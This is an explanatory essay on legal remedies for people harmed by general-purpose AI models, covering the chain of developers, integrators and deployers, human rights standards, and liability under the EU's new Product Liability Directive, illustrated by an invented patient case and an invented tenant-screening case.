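# Effective remedy when a general-purpose AI model causes harm

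## From the model's developer to the injured person

In most countries, a person injured by a product or service can go to court and claim compensation from whoever is responsible. That right is of little use without an effective remedy, meaning a procedure that the injured person can actually use and that can establish the wrong and repair it. An effective remedy is harder to get when AI causes the injury, and hardest with general-purpose models, because several companies usually stand between the model's developer and the injured person.

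A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, is an AI model that a company trains on broad data and others can use for many tasks and build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb for which models count as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which sets safety and transparency duties for AI. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly the computation used to train a model with a billion parameters, which is small by present standards. The rule has exceptions in both directions.

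### The companies in the chain

The first party is the developer, which EU law calls the provider of the model. It trains the model on a very large body of text and other data, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the data well. Further training makes the model follow instructions and refuse some requests. Nobody writes the answers in by hand. The developer chooses the data and runs the tests, so it knows more than anyone else about how the model behaves in general, but it may know almost nothing about any particular use of the model.

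Other companies then get the model in one of two ways. The developer can keep it on its own servers and sell access through an interface, usually called an API, which lets the customer's software send text to the model and get text back. This allows the developer to record the traffic, update the model or switch it off. Or the developer can publish the weights as a file for others to download and run, giving up most of its control. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) explains that this is why the Act relaxes some duties for openly released models. There may also be a reseller between the developer and the customer. For example, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) found that ByteDance reached OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's cloud.

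In the EU, the developer must give companies that build on its model a description of the model's intended tasks, instructions for integrating it, and an account of the data used to train and test it. But the European Commission notes that developers of free and open-source models may be exempt, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. A company can therefore build on a model that came without this information.

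The next company in the chain is the integrator, which adapts the model or builds a product on it. Integrators often adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) argue that such changes can add risk, intentionally or not, and that neither company is well placed to catch it, because the integrator may lack the access or information to find the risks it has added and the developer cannot foresee every modification. Under the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, a company that fine-tunes a model takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original training, and most use far less.

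The integrator builds the product around the model. It writes standing instructions that go ahead of every conversation (the system prompt), connects data sources such as a medical record, and designs the screen the user sees. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developer's instructions come first and companies further along the chain append their own. Each company sees only the instructions it wrote, and the user sees none of them. Microsoft suggested wording to its Azure customers that has the model decline to reveal its rules because they are "confidential and permanent".

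The deployer is the organisation that uses the finished product on or for people, such as an insurer, a landlord or a clinic. It decides who uses the product, for which questions, and whether an employee checks the output. Of the companies involved, it may understand the model least, but it deals with the affected person and often has records. Teichmann notes that deployers of systems classed as high-risk under the AI Act must keep the automatic logs for at least six months.

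The injured person sees an answer on a screen or a refusal in an email, and the deployer is usually the only company she can name.

### The patient and the applicant

Two invented cases illustrate the chain. In the first, a patient is taking a blood thinner after a clot in her leg. Before taking a new anti-inflammatory painkiller for her knee, she asks the assistant in her health insurer's app whether it is safe with her blood thinner. The assistant answers yes. She takes the painkiller for a week and ends up in hospital with a stomach bleed. An integrator built the assistant by fine-tuning a general-purpose model on conversations about health insurance, writing the instructions and connecting the members' medication records. The developer runs the model on its own servers and supplies it through an interface. The insurer offers the app under its own name.

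The answer was dangerous. The review *Prevention of Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Patients Receiving Direct Oral Anticoagulants* reports on a Danish cohort of 51,794 people who took blood thinners for clots in the veins. Those who also took anti-inflammatory painkillers had gastrointestinal bleeds at 2.24 times the rate of those who did not.

The patient cannot tell what went wrong inside the system. The general-purpose model may handle this combination of drugs badly, or fine-tuning on brisk customer-service answers may have removed a warning that the original model would have given. The integrator's instructions may have discouraged the assistant from sending members to a doctor, or the medication record may have listed the wrong drug.

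Oscar Health's *Oscar Unveils New Choices and AI Tools* (2025) announced a product like this for the American insurer's members, an agent "powered by OpenAI" that checks drug interactions, among other things. Oscar is both the insurer and the integrator, so the chain has one company fewer than the patient's. Oscar Health's *Introducing Oswell* describes testing by physicians and continuing review of a sample of conversations, and it carries a disclaimer that answers may be inaccurate and that no clinician reviews them. Other insurers use assistants for less risky tasks. UnitedHealthcare (2026) launched its assistant to about 6.5 million members in employer plans, but the tasks it lists are mostly administrative, such as cost estimates and claim status.

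It is hard to say how often such assistants give dangerous answers. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) put 230 everyday questions about two common painkillers to eight models, which wrongly approved between 14% and 60.5% of the doses that the labels prohibit. However, most of those models were small or old, and the test left out interactions with prescription drugs. *Evaluation of large language model responses to patient questions* (Khan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) reported a more favourable result. Two pharmacists rated answers to eleven common questions about blood thinners without knowing who or what had written them. For the newer blood thinners, their ratings of three chatbots did not differ significantly from their ratings of answers written by experts. But these were general questions, and the patient asked about her own two drugs. It is fair to assume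 that the assistant is right most of the time, but that does not help her and may make the one wrong answer harder to explain in court.

In the second case, a man applies to rent a flat. The landlord uses a screening tool that reads and ranks the applications. A different integrator built the tool on the same general-purpose model, without fine-tuning, by writing instructions on what makes a good tenant. The tool ranks the man near the bottom, the landlord turns him down, and he gets a two-line email. He does not know his rank and may not even know that the applications were ranked.

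In his case, unlike hers, no single sentence is plainly false. A low rank may be fair, or it may come from something in the instructions that should have had no influence. Neumann and colleagues gave six commercial models 40 scenarios in which the model had to rank people for a scarce resource, and varied where a description of a person's group appeared. Placing the description in the hidden instructions could shift the ranking further from the baseline than placing the same words in the user's message. The models are old, but the experiment shows how an integrator's choice could lower an applicant's rank without the landlord or the applicant being able to see it.

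### What a claimant has to prove

The injured person who brings the claim is the claimant, and in most legal systems she has to prove four things.

A claim requires a wrong or a defect. A wrong usually means fault, where the company intentionally or negligently breached a duty of care, for example by launching the assistant without testing it on common drug combinations. Some laws instead impose strict liability, which does not depend on fault. Under those laws, the claimant shows that the product was defective because it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient could try either route, while the applicant would more likely argue that the ranking was discriminatory.

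The injured person must also have suffered damage of a kind the law compensates. A stomach bleed clearly qualifies, but it is much less certain that a lost chance at a flat does.

The claim also requires a causal link between the company's failure and the patient's injury. The usual test is but-for causation, which is met if the harm would not have happened without the defendant's failure. The claim therefore fails unless the company's failure produced the wrong answer, the patient took the painkiller because of that answer and would not have taken it anyway, and the painkiller caused the bleed.

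Finally, she has to sue the right defendant. Even if she can prove everything else, her claim against the insurer fails if the law makes only the integrator liable. The rules on which companies can be liable differ between fault and strict liability.

Two further rules decide what happens when the facts stay unclear. The burden of proof says which side loses if a fact is not proved. Suppose the app kept no record of the conversation, the patient swears the assistant answered yes, and the judge cannot tell whether her memory is accurate. The burden on this point is hers, so she loses, although nobody has shown that she is wrong. (A law can soften this with a presumption, under which the court takes a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it.)

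The standard of proof is how convinced the judge has to be. In most civil cases, American and English courts require that a fact be more likely true than not. German courts set a higher standard, requiring the judge to be firmly and personally convinced.

The Danish figure shows that the same evidence can meet one standard of proof and fail another. If the combination multiplies the rate of bleeding by 2.24, then out of every 224 bleeds among people who take both drugs, about 100 would have happened anyway and 124 would not. On that evidence alone, it is 55% likely that the painkiller caused her bleed, which is just enough under the American and English standard but well short of the German one. At the low end of the study's margin of error, the multiple is 1.61 and the likelihood is 38%, so she would lose in all three countries. No sensible court would decide on this number alone, since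 it is an average from observational data and her own medical file would count for more.

### Why these claims are unusually hard

Much of this applies equally to a claim over a faulty ladder. Three features set claims over general-purpose models apart.

One difficulty is the number of companies involved. Cen and colleagues used over 13,000 public documents to identify about 9,700 organisations connected through the AI industry. Of these, 852 were within two steps downstream of OpenAI, counting only supply relationships. The documents leave out private deals, so the real network is larger. Lawyers call this difficulty the "problem of many hands", the subject of a report that Mozilla commissioned from the law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila in 2025. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a chain in which one company supplies the data, another trains the model, a third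 fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. It treats the problem as mainly one of evidence, because the claimant cannot show how much each company contributed, even if the harm was plainly foreseeable. There may also be no single culprit. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk can arise from the way the companies' components interact, and that each company tends to keep what it knows about risks to itself. In the patient's case, the developer, the integrator and the insurer could each blame the other two in good faith.

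The model's behaviour also varies from run to run. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent the same 70 requests to fourteen commercial deployments of language models, five times a day on two days. Each request asked whether documents about a medical device met a given requirement. Most verdicts held steady, but twelve of the fourteen deployments changed their verdict on at least one request. On one request, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times in a single day. So if the patient repeats her question a month later and the assistant now warns her against the painkiller, that proves very little about what it answered before, and a second yes would not be conclusive either. Suzuki, whose company built a fully repeatable system for comparison, also found that an openly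 available model gave identical output all 700 times when the server was set up for it. The variation therefore comes partly from how companies choose to run their models, which a claimant cannot control.

The last problem is that the defendants hold the evidence. An outside expert cannot simply test the same model, because the model is only part of the product. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 health questions to the same versions of GPT through the ChatGPT website and through the developer's interface, matching the settings as closely as they could. The answers differed systematically in length, format and how often the model asked for more information, but less in medical content. The tests included no conversation history or connected records, which would widen the differences in ordinary use. The paper mentions a recent lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT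 tailored its health answers to a user's religious identity and did not recommend immediate care for what was a blood clot in the lungs. No outsider can recreate that user's settings through the channels open to researchers.

Public records do not provide the missing information. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) notes that under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to the authorities and not to the public. The researchers also matched 1,901 AI incidents to companies' filings with the American securities regulator, and found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of them. If the insurer's assistant had given a hundred other members the same wrong answer, the patient would probably have no way of finding out.

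## What makes a remedy effective

The patient can fill in the complaints form in her insurer's app, the applicant can write back to the landlord, and both can go to court. Human rights law sets the standard for whether any of these routes is an effective remedy. Governments wrote that standard mainly to address abuses by officials, and the UN and the courts later extended it to harm done by companies.

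### Where the right comes from

The main worldwide source of the right to an effective remedy is Article 2(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty. A state that joins the Covenant must ensure that victims of a violation have an effective remedy, have a competent authority decide their claims, and develop the possibility of going to court. It must also enforce the remedies its authorities grant, so a judgment the winner can never collect on is not enough. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but declared that its main articles have no direct effect in American courts, so an American claimant must rely on ordinary federal and state law.

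Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, grants a similar right to a remedy before a "national authority", which need not be a court. In *Kudła v. Poland* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights held that the remedy must work in practice as well as in law. It must prevent or stop the violation, or give adequate redress for one that has already happened. Several procedures together may be enough even if none is enough alone.

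Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees more, but only for rights that EU law grants. It requires a tribunal, a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time, and legal aid for people who could not otherwise get effective access to justice.

In all three texts, the right to a remedy depends on the person having some other right. The patient has such a right if EU product liability law covers her injury. The applicant has one if the tool marked him down for his ethnic origin, because EU law prohibits such discrimination in housing offered to the public. If the tool marked him down for moving house too often, he may have no right for a remedy to protect, even if the ranking was unfair.

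EU law leaves most court procedure to the member states, within two limits that the EU's Court of Justice set out in *Rewe* (1976). The principle of equivalence bars a state from treating claims based on EU law less favourably than similar claims based on its own law. The principle of effectiveness bars procedural rules that make an EU right impossible to exercise in practice, and the Court later extended it to rules that make exercising the right excessively difficult.

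The *San Giorgio* case of 1983 shows how the principle of effectiveness can limit a rule of proof. Italy had charged a dairy importer for health inspections in breach of EU law, and the importer sought repayment. Italian law presumed that the company had passed the cost on to its customers, and accepted only documents as proof that it had not. The Court held that a state may not demand proof in a form that makes repayment virtually impossible. A patient whose insurer kept no record of the conversation could make a similar argument, although her claim would be against a company rather than the state that wrote the rule.

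All these duties fall on states, so the patient cannot claim damages from her insurer merely because no effective remedy exists. But the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, stated in General Comment 31 (2004) that states must also protect people against private companies. The Strasbourg Court applied the same idea to medicine in *Calvelli and Ciglio v. Italy* (2002), holding that a state must have independent courts that can find out why a patient died in medical care, public or private, and hold those responsible to account. It is unclear whether advice from an insurer's chatbot counts as medical care in this sense.

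### What companies should do themselves

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights address companies directly. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed these 31 principles unanimously in 2011, but they are not a treaty and nobody can sue over a breach of them. They ask companies to respect human rights and to help repair the harm they do. How much help a company owes depends on its part in the harm:

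- A company causes a harm if its own conduct brings it about. It should then provide a remedy or cooperate in one.
- A company contributes to a harm if it acts alongside others, or leads another company to do the harm. It should also provide a remedy or cooperate in one.
- A company is directly linked to a harm if it neither caused nor contributed to it, but a business partner did and the harm is connected with the company's own operations, products or services. It should use its influence over the partner. It may help with the remedy, but the Principles do not require it to.

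Suppose that fine-tuning removed a warning about blood thinners that the original model would have given. The integrator then caused the harm, and the insurer probably contributed if it offered the assistant to its members without checking how it handled drug questions. The developer seems only linked to the harm. But if it knew that light fine-tuning tends to remove medical warnings and did not document this, there is a good case that it contributed. The patient needs to know each company's role to decide whom to approach, but those roles depend on facts she cannot see. Legal liability is a separate question under national law.

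The UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) applies the Principles to states and companies that buy AI systems. The Council's Working Group on business and human rights, which drew on more than 75 written submissions, finds that many businesses are still at an early stage of identifying how the AI they use could affect people's rights. It also warns that companies pass accountability down the chain. It suggests that buyers use their bargaining power to make AI suppliers cooperate when someone needs a remedy. A single insurer has little bargaining power over a large developer, so the Working Group encourages buyers to act together. The report deals mainly with AI built for one task and does not directly cover development, so it is only a partial guide to what the developer of a general-purpose model should do.

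A grievance mechanism is a procedure through which people can raise a complaint and seek a remedy. The Guiding Principles distinguish three kinds: courts, public bodies outside the courts (such as an ombudsman or a regulator), and procedures run by companies or industry groups. The Working Group cites the consulting firm Accenture as an example of a company with a procedure for concerns about AI, but reports no results from that procedure. Under the Principles, a company's own procedure must not stop anyone from going to court.

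Principle 31 contains eight criteria for judging whether a mechanism outside the courts is effective. The last applies only to mechanisms that companies run themselves. The table applies all eight to a complaint by the patient to her insurer.

| Criterion | Meaning | The patient's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Users can trust it, and someone answers for its fairness | The team that bought the assistant does not decide the complaint |
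| Accessible | Users know about it and get help if they face obstacles | She can complain by phone from a hospital bed |
| Predictable | The steps, time frames and possible outcomes are clear | The insurer tells her when it will reply and whether it can offer compensation |
| Equitable | Users have reasonable access to information, advice and expertise | She gets the record of the conversation and an independent pharmacist's opinion |
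| Transparent | The parties hear about progress, and the public can see how well it works | The insurer publishes how many such complaints it received and how they ended |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes respect international human rights | The insurer does not offer a token sum for a serious injury |
| A source of continuous learning | Lessons from complaints prevent further harm | The integrator tests the assistant on other drugs that are risky with blood thinners |
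| Based on engagement and dialogue | The company consults users and seeks agreement, and does not judge its own case | If she and the insurer cannot agree, an outside adjudicator decides |

Most of the criteria concern procedure, so an insurer could meet nearly all of them and still reject every complaint, provided it replied promptly and politely and kept good statistics.

### What counts as repair

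The UN General Assembly's 2005 Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation list five forms of reparation. They concern gross violations of human rights, such as torture, so a court need not follow them in a claim over a painkiller. The list is still useful because it separates kinds of repair that people tend to confuse.

Restitution returns the person to her position before the harm. Nobody can undo a stomach bleed, but the landlord could reconsider the application without the tool if the flat is still free. Britain provided restitution of a kind in 2020 when it dropped exam grades assigned by an algorithm and used teachers' assessments instead. That did not make up for the distress or the opportunities students had already lost.

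Compensation pays for harm that can be valued in money. The Dutch government, for example, offered €30,000 to families it had, with the help of an algorithm, wrongly accused of benefits fraud. The UN list expressly includes lost opportunities, which is the applicant's best argument if someone else has already moved in.

Rehabilitation means medical and psychological care, as well as legal and social services. Satisfaction includes establishing and publishing the facts, apologizing publicly, and sanctioning those responsible. Guarantees of non-repetition are changes that stop the same harm from happening again. In the patient's case, the integrator might set the assistant to refer every question about blood thinners to a pharmacist.

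Four common responses to a complaint fall short of this, although each can be part of a remedy:

- A fine punishes the company and may deter others, but the money goes to the state. The patient still has her hospital bill.
- An apology can provide satisfaction if the company admits what happened. "We are sorry that you had a poor experience" admits nothing.
- A complaints form only starts a procedure, and its value depends on the powers of whoever reads it. Under the AI Act, anyone can complain to a national supervisory authority about a breach of the Act, but the authority cannot award her compensation. The Working Group adds that existing mechanisms often lack resources and powers of enforcement.
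- A refund returns the price of the product, which may have nothing to do with the size of the harm. The patient's assistant came free with her insurance, so her refund would be zero.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It is the only binding international treaty devoted to AI, and it has a dedicated article on remedies. In the treaty's explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) describes a remedy as effective if it can directly put right the situation complained of, and as accessible if it has enough procedural safeguards to be meaningful to the person concerned.

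Article 14 of the treaty also gives states three specific duties. First, they must ensure that companies or authorities document relevant information about AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, share it with the bodies entitled to see it and, where appropriate, give it to the people affected. Second, they must ensure that the information is sufficient for those people to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". Third, they must ensure that people have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. The explanatory report adds that people must be able to use the information in the proceedings, so giving them thousands of pages of technical logs would not be enough. Under Article 15, people should also be notified, where appropriate, that they are dealing with an AI system and not a human.

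These duties would help the applicant more than the patient. The landlord made a decision about the applicant, and the ranking probably informed it substantially. The patient acted on a wrong answer, and nobody made a decision about her, so it is hard to see what she would contest. States also have discretion to decide which effects on human rights are significant and when a system has substantially informed a decision, and they may limit disclosure for reasons such as security.

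The treaty is weaker still on private companies. Under Article 3 (Council of Europe, 2024), each state must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a state can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces this choice through the drafts and concludes that the negotiators reduced protection, partly by deciding to regulate private companies only indirectly.

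The Council of Europe's AI treaty is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but in October 2026 it showed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. It cannot enter into force until at least three months after it has them, which means 2027 at the earliest.

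Even then, the treaty may change little for the patient if she lives in the EU. Norway and the EU have both declared that they will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies. The EU says it will do so through the AI Act and possibly other EU laws. The AI Act gives no right to compensation, so any money would have to come from those other laws.

### A good settlement and an unaffordable claim

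Suppose the insurer offers the patient €80,000, well above what a court would award. In return, she must drop her claim and tell nobody. The insurer admits nothing, and she never learns whether the fault lay in the model, the fine-tuning or the medication record.

The Strasbourg Court dealt with a similar problem in *Calvelli and Ciglio*. The parents of a baby who died shortly after birth had settled with the insurers of the doctor and the clinic. When the criminal case against the doctor became time-barred, they complained that Italy had failed to hold anyone responsible. The Court found no violation because the parents, by settling, had given up a civil trial, which it considered the best way to establish the doctor's responsibility.

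On this reasoning, the patient's settlement is compatible with an effective remedy if she could really have gone to court instead. She may well prefer the money and the privacy, since a trial would expose her medical history. But if she settled because she had no way to get the evidence, she had little choice, and her weak position probably also reduced the amount she received. Although the settlement is good compensation, it doesn't establish the truth or guarantee that the harm won't be repeated. It does nothing for other members who later ask the assistant the same question, unless the insurer chooses to fix the assistant.

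A right to sue can be worthless if the claimant cannot afford to use it. In *Airey v. Ireland* (1979), a woman who wanted a legal separation could get one only from the High Court. She could not pay a lawyer, and Ireland offered no legal aid for such cases. The government replied that she was free to represent herself. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of her right of access to a court, because the Convention protects rights that are "practical and effective" and not "theoretical or illusory". The Court did not require states to provide a free lawyer in every case, since they can instead make the procedure simple enough to manage without one.

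This problem could easily arise for the applicant. Suppose his claim is worth €6,000, each side would spend €15,000 on lawyers and experts, and the loser pays for both sides, roughly as in many European countries. He gains €6,000 if he wins and pays €30,000 if he loses. With a probability *p* of winning, his expected gain is 6,000*p* − 30,000(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 83%. Even with an 80% chance of winning, he would therefore be financially better off not suing. If each side instead bears its own costs, which is the usual rule in the United States, he would lose €9,000 even if he won. American housing discrimination law makes an exception and lets courts award legal fees to a successful claimant. The landlord and the integrator can make the same calculations, so they have little reason to fear his claim.

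Legal aid, a cheap tribunal or a joint claim by many applicants would change the result. If a hundred people in his position shared the same €30,000 risk, they would need only about a 5% chance of winning. In practice, a joint case would cost more than a single one, but far less than a hundred times as much.

### A fair chance or a result

On one view, a remedy is effective if it gives the claimant a fair chance to make her case. On the other, it is effective only if people who have been wronged actually receive reparation.

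The Strasbourg Court held in *Kudła* that a remedy can be effective even if a particular claimant is not certain to win. This is a good rule because some claims are unfounded, and a court cannot know which until it has examined them. The defendant also has a right to a fair trial. Compensating every injured person may be sensible, but an insurance scheme could do that without judges.

The case for the second view starts from the purpose of a remedy, which is to repair a wrong. A UN paper on technology companies, summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access to remedy and the technology sector* (2021), states that the affected people are the best judges of whether a remedy is effective in the circumstances. Their judgement is a useful check on companies that measure success by how quickly they close complaints, but it cannot be the only test, since someone who loses a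 bad claim will rarely call the procedure effective.

The two views lead to different conclusions when evidence is missing. Suppose the assistant gave a hundred members the same dangerous answer, all of them took the painkiller and bled because of it, and the app then deleted the conversations. Five members had taken screenshots. All hundred sue before impartial judges under the same rules of proof, and only those five win. Everyone had the same formal opportunity, but the procedure failed 95 people with good claims, and the companies benefited from their own poor records.

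The EU principle of effectiveness takes a reasonable middle position. No claimant is entitled to win, but a rule of proof that defeats nearly everyone with a good claim makes the right excessively difficult to exercise. This means judging a remedy by how people with well-founded claims fare as a group. But once the records are gone, perhaps nobody knows which claims are well founded, and the law has to determine who bears the risk of that uncertainty. The Working Group recommends shifting the burden of proof for AI-related harm to businesses and public authorities. Companies would then sometimes pay for bleeds that their assistant did not cause.

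### Five questions for any remedy

Taken together, these sources yield five questions that apply to a court claim as much as to a complaint to an insurer:

1. **Can the person learn what happened and who is behind it?** The Working Group treats transparency as a condition of remedy, because people who do not know that an AI system affected them cannot complain about it. The applicant already fails here.
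2. **Can she obtain the evidence?** Article 14 of the AI convention requires information sufficient to contest a decision, and Principle 31 requires reasonable access to information and expertise. An explanation written for the public will rarely be enough to prove a case.
3. **Can she prove the case at a cost she can bear?** This combines *San Giorgio* on impossible proof with *Airey* on unaffordable courts. The cost has to be bearable in relation to what the claim is worth, as well as to her income.
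4. **Does the repair fit the harm?** The five forms of reparation provide the options. Money suits a hospital bill, while an applicant who still needs somewhere to live may get more from a fresh decision.
5. **Does anything prevent a repetition?** Guarantees of non-repetition and the criterion of continuous learning both require this. It is the question that a claimant has least reason to press once she has her money, although it matters most to everyone else who uses the same model.

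## Who can be held liable along the chain

An injured person first has to find out who is responsible for the harm. From 9 December 2026, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries that their defective products cause, regardless of which company made the mistake. It replaces a directive from 1985, when few consumer products contained software.

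### Which products the Directive covers

The Directive applies to products that a company first places on the EU market, or first puts into service, after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December. Because the 1985 directive continues to govern only products marketed before 9 December, neither law would have covered a product launched that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May 2026.

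Governments have to write a directive into national law, a step called transposition. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey dated 24 June, found that only Hungary had finished. Thirteen states, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, were working on it. The other thirteen, including France, Spain and Poland, had taken no significant public step. Some will have caught up since, but the firm expected several to miss the 9 December deadline.

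Claimants would be worse off in a country that transposed the directive into national law late. In *Faccini Dori* (1994), the EU's Court of Justice held that nobody can rely on a directive against a private company if the state has not transposed it. National judges must read their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and under *Francovich* (1991) the injured person can sometimes claim damages from the state instead. A patient in such a country might therefore have to sue her government for what the insurer would have owed her.

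Models put on the market before the cut-off date stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software, and lawyers argued for decades over whether it covered any. But a later version of such a model can fall under the new law. Under that law's recitals, which introduce and explain its articles, a substantially modified product counts as new from the date of the modification, even if the change comes through a software update or an AI system's continued learning. A new generation of a model released in 2027 is almost certainly a new product, while a small correction to a 2025 model is not. It is less clear whether a model becomes a new product when its developer noticeably changes its behaviour but keeps its name.

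An integrator can also build a new product on an old model. Suppose the patient's assistant went on sale in January 2027 and runs on a model first marketed in 2025. The new Directive covers the assistant, and the integrator is liable for the model inside it. But the developer could argue that only the 1985 rules apply to its model, because the model was first marketed in 2025. The Directive does not expressly address this.

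The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, but a substantial modification restarts that period. Within it, the patient has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a company that can be liable. The last condition helps her because she cannot see into the chain of companies behind the product.

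### The companies the patient can sue

Several companies can be liable for the same injury, each in a different capacity.

| Company | Why it can be liable | How it could avoid liability by pointing elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | It counts as a manufacturer because the app carries its name | It cannot |
| Integrator | It is a manufacturer because it developed the assistant | It cannot |
| Developer | It made a component, if the model was itself defective and made the assistant defective | It proves that the integrator's design or instructions caused the defect |
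| Importer or authorised representative | It answers alongside a developer based outside the EU | It can dispute the same points as the developer |
| Distributor, such as a reseller | Nobody can identify a liable company in the EU | It names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request |

The insurer's liability is the most useful to the patient, because the insurer is the only company she can name. The Court of Justice read similar wording in the 1985 directive strictly in *Fennia* (2022), a case about a fire in a coffee machine made by a Philips subsidiary. It held that a company whose name is on a product counts as its producer, even if it does not present itself as the producer in any other way. The insurer would therefore probably still be liable if the app said it was "powered by" another company. The Directive also covers products that businesses give away, so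 it does not matter that the app is free.

A deployer is much less exposed to liability if it leaves its name off the product. If a clinic had used the assistant under the integrator's brand, the clinic would not be a manufacturer, and the patient could sue it only for fault under national law.

Many large developers are based in the United States or China. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the Directive lets her sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, a company in the EU appointed in writing for specified tasks. The AI Act requires most model developers outside the EU to appoint a representative, who seems to qualify. There may be no importer if the developer sells access directly to European customers over the internet. If there is neither an importer nor a representative, she can sue a "fulfilment service provider", but the Directive defines this as a company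 that offers at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching, and hardly any company in the software supply chain does.

Distributors come last, and she can use their one-month deadline to find out cheaply who else is in the chain. The same rule can apply to an app store that lets consumers buy from traders, but only if an average consumer would think that the store, or someone under its control, provided the app. According to Faegre Drinker, Denmark's draft law would go further by keeping the country's existing rule that a distributor is liable unless it proves it was not at fault.

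### Is a model a product?

The Directive's definition of a product includes software, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the recitals give AI systems as an example. The recitals also count software developers as manufacturers, "including AI system providers" as the AI Act defines them. Under that Act, a general-purpose model is not an AI system until further parts, such as a user interface, are added. This wording therefore does not name the model's developer, but it does not exclude one either. It would be odd to treat the developer of an operating system as a manufacturer but not the company that trained a model.

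The model inside the patient's assistant is a component whether a court treats it as a product or a service. The term covers any item, tangible or not, that a manufacturer integrates into a product or connects with it. If a court regarded the developer's hosted access as a service, it would probably be a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions, and related services are also components. Whether the model is itself a product matters only if nobody authorised the connection. For example, if the patient had linked a chatbot to an electronic pill dispenser without the dispenser maker's agreement, she could sue the chatbot's developer only if the model is a product in its own right.

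The defendants' better argument is that the patient's injury came from information. The recitals exclude information from the definition of a product, along with the content of media files and e-books. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. An insurer could argue that a wrong sentence in an app is no different from one in a newspaper.

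The patient can reply that the software generated this sentence in response to her question and did not display text that someone had written. The recitals refer to damage that software causes "through its execution". This seems the better view, since otherwise the Directive would cover AI systems that steer cars but not most of what language models do. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the question.

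### How the companies can blame each other

Article 11 of the Directive contains two defences that can shift liability along the chain. Under point (f), the maker of a component is not liable if it proves that the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. The developer might show, for example, that the integrator's system prompt told the model to keep answers short and not to send members to a doctor. Point (g) covers a company whose only basis for liability is that it modified someone else's product. That company is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part its modification did not affect.

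The defence in point (g) works well for a refurbished washing machine with a new motor and an old door. In a fine-tuned model, it is hard to find a part that the modification did not affect, because even training on billing questions can change how the model answers medical ones. The integrator also cannot use this defence for the assistant, because the integrator is its manufacturer.

Each company has to prove its own defence, but the developer needs one only if the patient first proves that the model itself was defective. To claim against the integrator or the insurer, she only has to prove that the assistant was defective. If nobody can tell whether the warning was missing from the original model or was lost in fine-tuning, her claim against the developer may fail while the other two succeed. Her lawyer would probably start with the insurer and the integrator, and add the developer if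 those two might be unable to pay.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose dividing responsibility by running the same tests on the original model and the modified one. If the original does not give the harmful answer at a statistically significant rate, they would hold only the modifier liable. If it does, they would hold the developer liable, or both companies if both contributed. This is a sensible starting point, but statistical significance alone cannot determine each company's share of the damages. If the original model approves the dangerous combination in 2% of runs and the fine-tuned one in 10%, both companies contributed, and they could still dispute their shares for years. The test also requires access to the original model, so Hacker and Holweg suggest a store where developers could voluntarily deposit reference copies. A new law could then presume that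 a developer who had not deposited a copy was responsible, unless it showed otherwise.

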